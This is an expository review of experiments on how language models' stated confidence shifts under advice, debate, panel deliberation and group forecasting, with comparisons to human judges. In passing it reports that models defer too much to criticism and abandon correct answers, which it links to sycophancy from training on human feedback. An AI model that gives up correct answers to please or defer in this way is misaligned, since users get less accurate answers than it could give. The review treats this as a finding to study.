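In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. It was right about 76% of the time. The researchers measured its confidence using its token probabilities, rescaled to fit its accuracy.

A second prompt repeated the question and described advice from another language model. Gemma's first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx". The advice agreed with that answer, disagreed with it or was masked, and the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as anything from 50% to 100%. Gemma answered the same 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting conditions. The researchers made up the adviser and its answers, so it could disagree with Gemma whether or not Gemma was right.

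They tracked confidence in the option Gemma chose first, even if it later switched, and compared the final figure with what Bayes' rule would give:

| Adviser | First answer | Answers changed | Final confidence minus Bayesian value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Hidden | about 12% | +0.1 points |
| Masked | Visible | 0% | +21.0 |
| Agrees | Hidden | near 0% | +5.1 |
| Agrees | Visible | 0% | +9.0 |
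| Disagrees | Hidden | 85.0% | −30.0 |
| Disagrees | Visible | 39.2% | +8.6 |

### A boost from seeing one's own choice

When the adviser is masked, the second prompt contains no new evidence about the city, so Gemma's confidence should not change. It stayed the same when the first answer was hidden. When the first answer was visible, Gemma's confidence rose by about 21 points and it never changed its answer. Psychologists call the human version choice-supportive bias. For example, people who have just judged which way a field of dots is moving shift their later estimate of the exact direction toward that judgment.

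To check whether Gemma was simply copying the answer in front of it, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes, and planted the wrong answer as its own. Gemma changed 74.5% of the planted answers and only 8.8% of its real ones, so its answers still depended on the question. But it kept about a quarter of the planted errors even on this trivial task, which suggests that copying has some effect.

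The boost depended on whose answer it was. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time if it was visible and 31.3% if it was hidden, which was not a significant difference. This fits the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. They asked for confidence in all four options of each question, so three quarters of the answers they tested were wrong, yet models still gave answers higher confidence when they were presented as the model's own. Presenting the answer as the user's lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how they measured confidence. A discussion system could likewise present each agent's earlier answer as the user's.

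### Too much weight on disagreement

Let *c* be the model's confidence in its first answer and *a* the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, Bayes' rule for a two-option question gives

P(first answer is right) = *c*(1 − *a*) / [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*]

Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Confidence in the first answer should fall to 0.24/0.38, or 63%, and the model should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its updates against opposing advice were on average 2.58 times the Bayesian size. At that ratio, confidence in this example would fall by 43 points instead of 17, to 37%. The model would then switch to the other option with 63% confidence. Anyone who recorded only its confidence in its current answer would see 63% in both cases and miss the error.

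Agreement raised confidence by nearly the right amount. The same adviser's support should raise 80% to 90%, and Gemma's average ratio for supporting advice, 1.095, would raise it to 91%. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may have made models too deferential to criticism. They add that ordinary sycophancy should also exaggerate the effect of agreement, which didn't happen.

An average ratio is a shaky summary, because it becomes very large whenever the correct update is close to zero. The points at which Gemma switched are easier to interpret. A Bayesian should follow a dissenting adviser only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not at much higher levels of confidence:

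| Stated accuracy of dissenting adviser | Bayesian switches below | Gemma mostly switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

So an adviser described as no better than a coin toss had the influence of one that is right 77% of the time. Above each of these levels, switching fell steeply.

Overreaction on this scale can distort the ranking of answers by confidence as well as their calibration. An answer that starts at 92% should still be at 88% after an adviser who is right 60% of the time disagrees with it, but Gemma's confidence fell to about 50%. The answer would then rank below one that started at 70% and was never challenged.

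The Bayesian formula assumes that the adviser's errors are independent of Gemma's, although the prompt described the adviser as trained on the same dataset. Allowing for shared errors makes Gemma's overreaction look larger. If an adviser with 70% accuracy repeated 70% of Gemma's mistakes, instead of the 30% that independence implies, its disagreement should lower Gemma's confidence from 80% to only 73%.

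The other models behaved broadly similarly. Gemma 3 27B overreacted to opposing advice by a factor of 3.40 and GPT-4o by 2.44. But GPT-4o's confidence was already 15 points too low when its answer was hidden and the adviser masked, so about half of its 31-point shortfall after hidden disagreement may not be due to advice. OpenAI doesn't release o1-preview's token probabilities, so the comparison for that model covers only its answers. After disagreement, o1-preview changed 81.8% of its answers when they were hidden and 36.2% when they were visible.

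### When the two effects inflate or deflate

Most discussion systems show agents their earlier answers, so the two effects act together. In the example, Gemma overreacted to disagreement by a factor of 2.0 once the boost from seeing its own answer was subtracted. Its confidence fell 34 points because of the disagreement and rose 21 because it saw its answer, ending at 67%, close to the correct 63%. The final confidence can therefore look reasonable because two large errors mostly offset each other.

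How they balance depends on the model and on how often peers disagree. These are the departures from Bayes' rule with the first answer visible:

| Model | Peer agrees | Peer disagrees | Errors cancel when peers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +9.0 points | +8.6 | never |
| Gemma 3 27B | +6.9 | +0.7 | never |
| GPT-4o | +4.7 | −25.0 | 16% of the time |

If GPT-4o agents met disagreement 10% of the time, their confidence in their first answers would average about 2 points too high. If they met it 40% of the time, it would average about 7 points too low. The same model would therefore look overconfident on easy questions, where peers rarely disagree, and underconfident on contentious ones. This is a rough projection because it assumes that agents hear from one peer at a time, with the same mix of stated accuracies as in the experiment.

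Overreacting to criticism could still make confidence more informative when the criticism comes from real peers. They tend to disagree more with wrong answers, so confidence would fall most where errors are most common. The invented adviser opposed right and wrong answers equally, so it lowered confidence without making it more informative. The boost from seeing one's own answer doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones either, because it applies to every answer an agent gives.

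Debate can also either raise or lower confidence in newer models. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, natural debate raised the probability of the option a member held by 4.8 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.9 points for Inkling. When one member was instructed to oppose whatever it read, that probability fell by 2.5 points for Qwen and 3.9 points for Inkling. In the natural debates, more than half of the corresponding replies had expressed strong agreement. These shifts were much smaller than Gemma's, and members rarely switched options.

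Other models give way far more easily. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, ran debates among five copies of a model in which each agent saw one peer's answer. With most models, an agent that had disagreed with its peer moved to the peer's answer more often than it repeated its own. This is consistent with the boost from seeing one's own answer, which makes agents more likely to keep that answer, though not necessarily enough to resist a peer.

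Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each option. Every answer it reads adds a weight to the count for that option, *w*ₛ for its own and *w*ₚ for its peer's. The chance of moving to the peer's answer minus the chance of staying is then

[(count for peer's answer − count for own answer) + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₛ)] / total count

The first difference reflects what the agent believes, and the second reflects only who gave each answer. Removing the labels "self" and "peer" from the prompt should make the weights equal. For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, doing so reduced the gap between moving and staying from 0.608 to 0.024, so nearly all of that model's deference depended on the labels. The experiment measured answers, and nobody has checked whether removing the labels also corrects confidence.

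### Confidence that persists between rounds

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, measured how far confidence persists in a real panel. Three GPT-5.5 Chat agents, acting as a skeptic, an advocate and a subject expert, judged whether a text supported a claim in 1,950 examples from six datasets. They judged independently, then read one another's arguments and judged again.

Second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence but at only 0.10 with correctness. Answers given 60% to 70% confidence were right 62.9% of the time, while those given 90% or more were right only about 58% of the time. Confidence still became modestly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.535, barely above chance, to 0.606.

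The correlation of 0.69 doesn't prove anchoring. The three agents had the same evidence, and their second-round arguments mostly resembled those of the first round in meaning. A rational judge that learns nothing new should repeat its first number exactly, which would give a correlation of 1. The problem is that the agents kept so much of a first number that was nearly worthless. Lowering every confidence score equally wouldn't change the correlation, so it can't show whether confidence rose or fell overall.

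The rise in AUROC also doesn't show that peers were responsible. Ji's single-judge comparison used a different model, GPT-5 mini, so it is unknown what a GPT-5.5 agent would have done by reconsidering alone. The figures also seem to pool all six datasets. On one of them, the panel rejected almost every claim and was right about half the time, and confident rejections there could have lowered the accuracy of the top confidence range.

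Stated confidence may persist because it reflects a model's commitment to its answer more than the evidence for that answer. After Kumaran removed everything that stated confidence shared with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted whether a model would stand by its answer, but it barely helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In two Gemma models, the internal state just after answering indicated whether the model would later stand by its answer, before any prompt had raised the question. An agent that will keep its answer may therefore also keep its stated confidence, whatever its peers have argued.

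The two-model debates in *CRAwDAD* fit this account. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, each with about 32 billion parameters, answered 10,112 yes-or-no questions and debated only when they disagreed. Models that defended their answer kept their confidence, and models that gave in often became more confident. Average confidence in the current answer therefore rose after debates, even though each disagreement showed that one of the two models was wrong.

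A model that gives in can make a huge update. Suppose it was 90% sure of "yes" and ends up 95% sure of "no". Its odds for "no" have risen from 1:9 to 19:1, a factor of 171, while the opinion alone of an adviser that is right 90% of the time justifies a factor of 9. An argument can justify a larger update than an opinion, for instance by exposing an arithmetic mistake, and these arguments were often good. Debate raised Qwen3's accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0% to 87.5%. In 577 cases, the first model was wrong with more than 90% confidence and its peer corrected it.

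These models tended either to keep their first answers at full confidence or to abandon them completely, much as Gemma did on either side of its switching point. Instructing the first speaker to be confident may have exaggerated this pattern.

### The first speaker

An agent can also favor an answer merely because it came first in the discussion, even if another agent gave it. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested this on about 800 multiple-choice questions with teams of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, using ten combinations of models. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and each could read everything said before.

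| | Stronger model speaks first | Stronger model speaks last |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer prevails in disagreements | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Team accuracy | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Working alone, the stronger models averaged 62.3% and the weaker ones 41.3%, so the teams did better than their best member in either order.

The position of the text in the prompt probably doesn't explain the effect, because Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and co-authors in which independently written opinions had more influence when they came later. In a debate with turns, however, only the first speaker forms its answer without seeing anyone else's. Later speakers have no answer of their own on record when they first see a peer's. Gemma was in a similar position when its first answer was hidden, and it gave in to disagreement more than twice as often. A stronger model that speaks last also faces two weaker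 agents that may already agree, so part of the effect could come from following the majority.

If this explanation is right, collecting independent answers before the discussion should weaken the effect. Ji's panel did so, and the order of speakers changed its accuracy by 4 points or less on five of the six datasets. Repeating one of Ji's tests on 120 examples could change accuracy by about 3.3 points, so most of these differences may be noise. On the sixth dataset, a set of scientific claims, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the order. The verdicts also tended to shift toward the first speaker's position, with more claims accepted when the advocate began and more rejected when the skeptic did.

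Making an agent less agreeable helps if it is the stronger model. When Xu and colleagues had the stronger model speak last, telling it to be less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 points and the team's accuracy by 1.6 points. Telling it to be more agreeable cut accuracy by 5.1 points, and telling the weaker models to be less agreeable cut it by 2.4. Making the stronger model less agreeable and the weaker ones more agreeable raised the stronger model's influence further, but accuracy was slightly lower than when only the stronger model was made less agreeable, presumably because the weaker models sometimes had useful information.

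*Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) likewise reports that the agent that opened a simulated debate won significantly more than half the time, whichever side it was on. Neither experiment measured confidence. If later speakers adopt the opening answer and defend it as their own, seeing it in their next prompt might also raise their confidence in it, but that would need testing.

### A stated number

Anchoring, in its original sense, is the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the first number they saw, as in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiments. *Beyond Inefficiency* cites research in which the first offer had this effect on language models negotiating a price, though less so on reasoning models. In a discussion, the most likely anchors are the confidence scores that agents read from their peers. A number in the instructions could also act as an anchor, and may have done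 so when Prasad and Nguyen told debaters that their odds were even.

A number can also be real evidence, and it is not a mistake to follow it in that case. Models in *CRAwDAD* were more likely to give in to a more confident opponent, but that opponent may also have had better arguments. Gemma's reaction to the adviser's stated accuracy shows how to tell whether a number is acting as evidence or as an anchor. When the adviser disagreed, a higher stated accuracy made Gemma more likely to abandon its first answer. If 90% had acted as an anchor, it would have pulled Gemma's confidence in that answer up toward 90%. Gemma was evidently using the figure as information about the adviser, although it gave the advice too much weight.

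## Panels of judges whose confidence falls and partly recovers

Ji's agents stated their confidence twice, before and after reading one another's arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro and colleagues asked judges for their confidence three times: before reading a debate between two other models, after reading it, and after discussing it with fellow judges. The model judges' confidence fell after the debate and partly recovered after the discussion. The human judges' confidence rose at both stages.

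### One hundred pairs of statements

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion, black holes and quantum computers. In one pair, the true statement is that in 2022 Frontier became the first public exascale computer, which can do a billion billion calculations per second. The false one is that it became the first public petascale computer, a much slower kind. Each topic also has a true and a false general belief. Someone who thinks that exascale computers don't exist yet will tend to choose the false statement about Frontier.

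For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read the debate and did both again.

Each model judge in a panel had a general belief written into its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A "true-belief judge" had the true version of the belief, and a "false-belief judge" had the false one. Panels of three were split two to one between the two kinds, and panels of seven were split four to three. Every debate went to panels with a true-belief majority and panels with a false-belief majority, which, at a given size, differed only in one judge's belief.

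Homogeneous panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels drew on five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each judge also had an invented demographic profile. In the discussion, judges shared their main points, replied to one another and gave a final verdict.

The study also had 507 human judges, although the groups in its results tables add up to 493. The judges reported their existing general beliefs and had to answer without looking anything up. Some read a debate alone. Others read one and then joined either a text chat of two to four people, which a neutral coordinator closed after 3 to 10 minutes, or an exchange with two models.

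### A fall of about four points

These are the averages for the model panels. Accuracy is measured for individual judges in the four panels that deliberated freely, and for the panel's decision in the other three.

| Panel | Confidence before | After debate | After deliberation | Accuracy before | After debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies | 84.5 | 80.0 | 81.6 | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
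| 7 copies | 84.6 | 79.9 | 81.3 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 diverse judges | 85.0 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 diverse judges | 85.4 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |
| 3 copies, had to agree | 84.4 | 80.0 | not asked | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 copies, vote only | 84.5 | 81.2 | none held | 50.5% | 53.8% | none held |
| 7 copies, vote only | 84.5 | 80.8 | none held | 52.5% | 56.3% | none held |

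Confidence fell by 3.3 to 4.7 points after the debate in all seven arrangements. Carro and colleagues treat the seven as independent replications, but five of them used the same model to judge the same debates, so they are closer to one result measured several times.

The debate seems to have lowered confidence almost equally for right and wrong answers. Before the debate, true-belief judges in the panels of three copies were right 91% of the time and false-belief judges 11%, so the two groups can stand in for right and wrong answers. One kind of panel has twice as many true-belief judges as false-belief judges and the other has the reverse, so each group's average confidence can be worked out from the two kinds of panel. It fell by about 4.2 points among true-belief judges and 4.8 among false-belief judges, a difference of only 0.6 points.

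Those ratings refer to whichever statement a judge favored at the time, so they don't show whether the judge changed answers, which has to be checked separately. The published counts of reversals give the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that judges abandoned at each stage. The last row covers the 127 people who deliberated with other people.

| Judges | Right answers abandoned after debate | Wrong answers abandoned after debate | Right answers abandoned in deliberation | Wrong answers abandoned in deliberation |
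|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies | 11% | 11% | 14% | 13% |
| 7 copies | 11% | 12% | 13% | 7% |
| 3 diverse judges | 16% | 23% | 8% | 21% |
| 7 diverse judges | 19% | 22% | 9% | 27% |
| People | 11% | 34% | 9% | 13% |

In homogeneous panels, the debate led judges to abandon right and wrong answers equally often. If each judge had rated its original statement throughout, the average change in rating would therefore have been nearly the same for right and wrong first answers, and the score on the test for deflation would have been close to zero. Diverse panels do slightly better on this test because the debate led their judges to abandon somewhat more of their wrong answers.

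If the debate made confidence more informative, weighting votes by confidence should help more after the debate than before it. In panels of seven copies, the weighted vote beat a simple majority by 10.6 points before the debate (63.1% against 52.5%) but by only 5.8 points afterwards (62.1% against 56.3%). The weights came from recalibrated scores, so the general fall in confidence may have changed some of the results, but either way the debate didn't make the scores more useful for voting.

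### Recovery among the judges who were mostly wrong

Deliberation raised average confidence by 0.5 to 1.6 points, but it remained 2.6 to 4.1 points below its starting level. Almost all of the recovery came from false-belief judges, whose confidence rose by 1.7 to 3.5 points, depending on the panel. Among true-belief judges, the change was between −0.7 and +0.4 points.

This was enough to remove what little information the scores carried. In panels of three copies, true-belief judges were about 3 points more confident than false-belief judges after the debate, but the two groups were within a point of each other after deliberation. The final scores had an AUROC of 0.44 and 0.48 in the two sizes of homogeneous panel, slightly worse than chance, and 0.59 and 0.61 in diverse panels.

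It is harder to say how much discrimination there was to lose, because Carro and colleagues report the earlier AUROC only for each kind of judge separately. After the debate it was between 0.83 and 0.89 for true-belief judges and between 0.10 and 0.37 for false-belief judges. Both ranges arise because judges were 4 to 13 points more confident in answers that matched the belief in their prompt. Those answers are usually right for a true-belief judge, so its confidence seems to detect errors very well. They are usually wrong for a false-belief judge, which therefore tends to be more confident when it is wrong. In a regression that included both factors, matching the prompt added 10.0 points of confidence and being right added 3.5.

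In homogeneous panels, judges that changed their answer during deliberation lost 3.6 to 3.8 points of confidence, and judges that kept theirs gained 2.0 to 2.4. The loss seems modest only because the final rating measures confidence in the new answer, not the original one.

Judges that switched in diverse panels gained 1.1 points of confidence. The same happened in *CRAwDAD*, whose debaters were also two different models. A model that immediately agreed with the first speaker was very confident, even if the first speaker hadn't been. Models may treat being persuaded by a different model as stronger evidence than giving in to a copy, and it arguably is. But nobody has tested whether the judges responded to the source or to better arguments.

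### Conformity and the gain in diverse panels

The debate moved judges further toward the belief in their prompt, and deliberation moved them back toward their panel's majority. In panels of three copies, the accuracy of judges given a true belief rose from 91.2% to 97.1% after the debate, then fell to 84.7% after deliberation. The accuracy of judges given a false belief fell from 10.9% to 3.9%, then rose to 15.3%. Overall accuracy stayed near 50% because the changes in the two groups nearly cancelled out.

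A judge in the minority changed its answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a judge in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of that drop was in panels with a true-belief majority, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Failure to agree counted as an error, but this happened in only 4.1% of panels.

Deliberation clearly helped in only one arrangement, the diverse panels of seven, where accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The same judges had started at 61.3% before the debate, so half of that gain recovered what they lost during it, although the loss wasn't statistically significant. These panels abandoned wrong answers three times as often as right ones. Their average confidence rose by only half a point, so most of the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy.

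Conformity could explain some of this. Judges in diverse panels held the false beliefs less firmly, so more of them favored the right statement from the start, and following the majority more often led to the right answer. But conformity can't easily explain how often judges in the minority changed their answers. In diverse panels of seven, minority judges with true beliefs changed their answer 11.1% of the time, and those with false beliefs 27.8%. In homogeneous panels of seven, the rates were 16.5% and 8.6%. Right answers therefore had an advantage in diverse panels that didn't come only from the number of judges who held them.

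Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views may be more persuasive than right ones among copies of the same model. The evidence is weak because the difference in panels of three was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The cause of the diverse panels' advantage is also uncertain, because their judges differed in both model and demographic profile. If false beliefs were easier to dislodge in some of the other models, those models might also have improved in panels of their own copies.

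### Confidence among people

Here are the human results, with people who heard from a single adviser for comparison:

| What people read or did | People | Confidence before | After reading | After deliberation | Accuracy before | After reading | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 80 | 57.4 | 73.4 | none held | 51.3% | 48.8% | none held |
| Debate | 92 | 58.2 | 67.9 | none held | 41.3% | 57.6% | none held |
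| Debate, then other people | 127 | 56.3 | 65.8 | 71.1 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then two models | 105 | 63.5 | 71.1 | 76.1 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The debate raised people's confidence and also led them to abandon wrong answers more often than right ones. After reading it, those who went on to deliberate with others abandoned 34% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, and those who judged alone had almost the same rates. An adviser arguing for one side raised confidence more than a debate did and left accuracy slightly lower.

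Some evidence suggests that confidence also rose more in people who were right. Among people who later deliberated with others, it rose by 11.6 points for those with a true general belief and 6.2 points for those with a false one. For people judging alone, the rises were 10.9 and 8.4. But among people who later talked to models, the rises were nearly equal, at 7.5 and 7.9. General belief is also a rougher proxy for right and wrong answers in people than in the model judges.

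Judgments made with high confidence after the debate were more often right. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 75.0% of those with a confidence of 85 or more, which made up 27.6% of the total. The rest must have been right about 56% of the time. The confidence scores were therefore useful, but there is no matching figure from before the debate to show whether the debate made them so. When the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in two more groups than a simple majority did, both before and after the debate.

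An earlier experiment supports the finding that debate helps people more than a single adviser does. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims in 448 debate sessions and 448 sessions with one adviser. After debates, both groups' confidence moved about 15 points toward the truth. After sessions with one adviser, skeptics' confidence moved 7 points toward the truth, while that of people with mainstream views moved 13 points away from it.

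The final Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser. Debate judges were right 70.1% of the time, so stating 70% confidence for every claim would have scored better, at 0.210. The rating scale may explain part of this shortfall. A guess on a true-or-false question has a 50% chance of being right, but people may use a rating of 30 to mean "not very sure", which is scored as a belief that they are probably wrong. Carro and colleagues used the same kind of scale.

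Deliberation among people seems simply to have inflated their confidence. It raised average confidence from 65.8% to 71.1%, while accuracy slipped from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confidence rose almost equally for people with a true general belief (5.3 points) and those with a false one (5.4 points), although after the debate the first group was right 73% of the time and the second 48%. Only 13 of the 127 people changed their answer, seven of them for the worse.

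The same thing happened when people deliberated with two models. Both groups became about 5 points more confident, but accuracy rose by only 2.9 points, which was not statistically significant with 105 people.

Having to defend an answer may be enough to cause this. In *Does interacting with others make you more confident in your judgments?*, Gonzalez describes three studies, published with Heath in 1995, that tested several reasons why interaction makes people overconfident. The best-fitting explanation was that people become surer of a choice by explaining or justifying it to others. That would raise confidence in right and wrong answers alike, as happened here, even without new evidence.

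### How much of the fall comes from the induced beliefs

Carro and colleagues also tested single judges with and without a belief in their prompt, so it is possible to see how much the belief contributed. The table gives the change in confidence after reading a debate:

| Judge | No belief in the prompt | True or false belief in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.4 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
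| GPT-4o | +0.3 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.8 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.8 | −5.1 |

Without an induced belief, the confidence of four of the five models stayed within a point of where it began. Most of the fall in the panels therefore seems to come from inducing beliefs, and it does not show that reading a debate generally makes models less confident. The confidence of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, stayed above 93 in every condition. In one condition, the accuracy of its true-belief judges fell from 61.5% to 28.4%, while their confidence rose from 93.8 to 94.3.

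Among GPT-5.2 judges whose prompt gave them a true belief, accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5% right after the debate, but confidence fell from 86.6 to 80.3. The drop in confidence therefore isn't only due to a clash between a false belief and what the model knows.

The prompts may be responsible. They instructed judges to respond authentically from the assigned belief, but also allowed them to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have seen a conflict between these instructions. A judge trying to obey both could hedge whenever a debater argues against its assigned belief, whether or not the belief is true.

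The prompt also changed between the two ratings. Before the debate, judges gave only a statement and a number. Afterwards, they had to reason step by step first and use only their belief and the arguments. The study had no self-reflection control to separate the effect of this change from that of the debate. Scores stayed stable for judges with no induced belief, which suggests that the new prompt alone did little, but it might matter more for a judge that has been told what to believe.

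Other research suggests that models hold beliefs from a prompt only weakly. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts either in a convincing system prompt or through further training on documents that treated them as true. The prompted model used the false facts in practical tasks, but often abandoned them when a second model argued against them for four turns. The trained model usually defended them, unless they contradicted basic knowledge.

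In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that an ordinary Qwen3-8B model presented a false fact from its prompt as its own knowledge in only 9% of answers to simple questions. When it answered in line with such a fact, it almost always mentioned the fact's source. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more strongly in a readout of its internal activity than when the prompt contained no fact.

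The false-belief judges were harder to correct than Slocum and colleagues' prompted model. After the debate, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for judges running on Claude Sonnet 4 and from 16.7% to 5.6% for those running on GPT-5.2. This would make sense if the judges were role-playing the false belief, since one of the two debaters argued for it. A stated confidence of 80 would then be weak evidence of the probability the model itself assigns to the statement. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges were easier to correct, and their accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

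The induced beliefs also make calibration almost meaningless here, as misleading first impressions do in HiddenBench. Accuracy was near 50% because the researchers put a false belief in half of the prompts, so any fall in confidence would look like better calibration. This problem affects the comparison between homogeneous and diverse panels less, but it still matters there because the false beliefs worked better on some models than on others. The results probably apply better to systems in which agents receive misleading documents or instructions than to groups whose mistakes come from the models' own training.

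### Why people and models moved in opposite directions

The model panels began at 84 or 85 on the confidence scale and people at 56 to 63, but the models' higher starting level can't be the main reason their confidence fell. Gemini 3 Flash began at about 96 with or without an induced belief, and its confidence fell only when it had the induced belief. The starting level may still matter, because people had more room to rise. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), people who started out more confident also tended to lose confidence after learning what others thought.

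The debates also gave people more new information than they gave the models. People had started near chance, while the models without an induced belief were already right 85% to 93% of the time. More information often raises confidence more than accuracy, as it did in three studies reported in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008). The people who heard from a single adviser fit this pattern, with a 16-point rise in confidence and no gain in accuracy. Those who read a debate alone do not, because their accuracy rose by 16 points and their confidence by about 10.

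Models might also overreact to the debater who opposes them. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Gemma overreacted to opposing advice but not to supporting advice. A judge that does this should lose confidence after reading equally good arguments for both sides. Claude Sonnet 4 lost a little confidence without an induced belief, but the other four models did not. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that conflicting information had no significant effect on a model's confidence.

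The remaining difference is that people brought their own weakly held beliefs and could drop them without disobeying anyone, while the model judges had instructions to speak from induced beliefs. A fairer comparison would use events that happened after the models' training, so that models without induced beliefs would also start near chance and have something to learn from the debate.

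## Forecasting groups scored on real events

A forecaster gives a probability for a fixed statement, such as that US jobless claims will exceed 220,000 in a given week. If it changes its mind, its probability crosses 50% but still refers to the same statement, whereas the confidence of an agent that switches answers refers to the new answer. The outcome doesn't depend on the forecasts, so any improvement in the Brier score must come from better calibration or better resolution.

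A model can't have memorized an outcome that nobody knows yet, as Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues point out in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024). Many researchers instead use past events, whose outcomes a model may have memorized if they happened before its training ended. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models without any discussion among them. The advantage of frontier models over small local ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% on questions whose outcomes came after every model's training had ended.

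The main drawback of forecasts is noise. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time, so one outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was a good forecast.

### One exchange among three forecasters

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested groups of three models on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. The models forecast each question independently, read one another's forecasts and reasons once, and forecast again. The group's forecast was the median of the three. Diverse groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Homogeneous groups were three copies of one of these models, and each model handled about a third of the questions.

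The agents also received background information, which Gemini had condensed from public comments on Metaculus into three separate pieces per question. With shared information, every agent got all three pieces. With distributed information, each agent got a different one, as in a hidden profile, but nobody had arranged the pieces to mislead. These are the results in log loss, where lower is better:

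| Group | Information | Before | After | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Diverse | Distributed | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Identical | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Identical | Distributed | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

The improvement of 0.020 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to what actually happened rose from 60.6% to 61.8%. It is the only significant result of the four, and Schneider and Schramm didn't correct for running four tests. Multiplying the p-value by four, the simplest correction, gives 0.068. With distributed information, diverse groups improved by about the same amount, but the changes varied twice as much from question to question. A gain had to be at least 0.047 for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

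The paper doesn't directly compare the changes in diverse and identical groups, which is needed to show that diversity matters. With shared information, the changes differ by 0.040. This is about 2.5 standard errors if the two sets of changes are treated as independent, which is some evidence of a difference. With distributed information, the difference is 0.030, or 1.1 standard errors.

Most of the decline among identical models came from Gemini. With shared information, its groups' score worsened from 0.651 to 0.703, slightly worse than the 0.693 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. GPT-5 groups worsened by 0.009, and Claude groups improved by 0.002. With distributed information, both improved slightly. None of these changes was significant, so the safest reading is that copies gained nothing from the exchange. The copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that criticized one another's market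 forecasts didn't gain anything either.

Copies of a model may have little new information to exchange. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that a market of 1,000 agents running on one model contains about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between agents. At that correlation, three copies would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Different models should make more varied mistakes, but a survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), notes that the research on deliberation across models didn't measure this directly.

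### Did the groups pool information?

Schneider and Schramm expected deliberation to help most when each agent knew something the others didn't. The gains were nearly the same in both conditions, so they checked whether the information was useful at all. Before deliberating, agents with one or all three pieces of information did not forecast significantly better than agents with none.

Their printed example, a question about jobless claims for the week ending June 21, 2025, suggests why. One piece of information gave the latest weekly figures, 247,000 and 239,000, which were well above the threshold. Another described a weakening labor market, and the third listed the states where claims had risen or fallen most. An agent with the first piece had little to learn from the other two.

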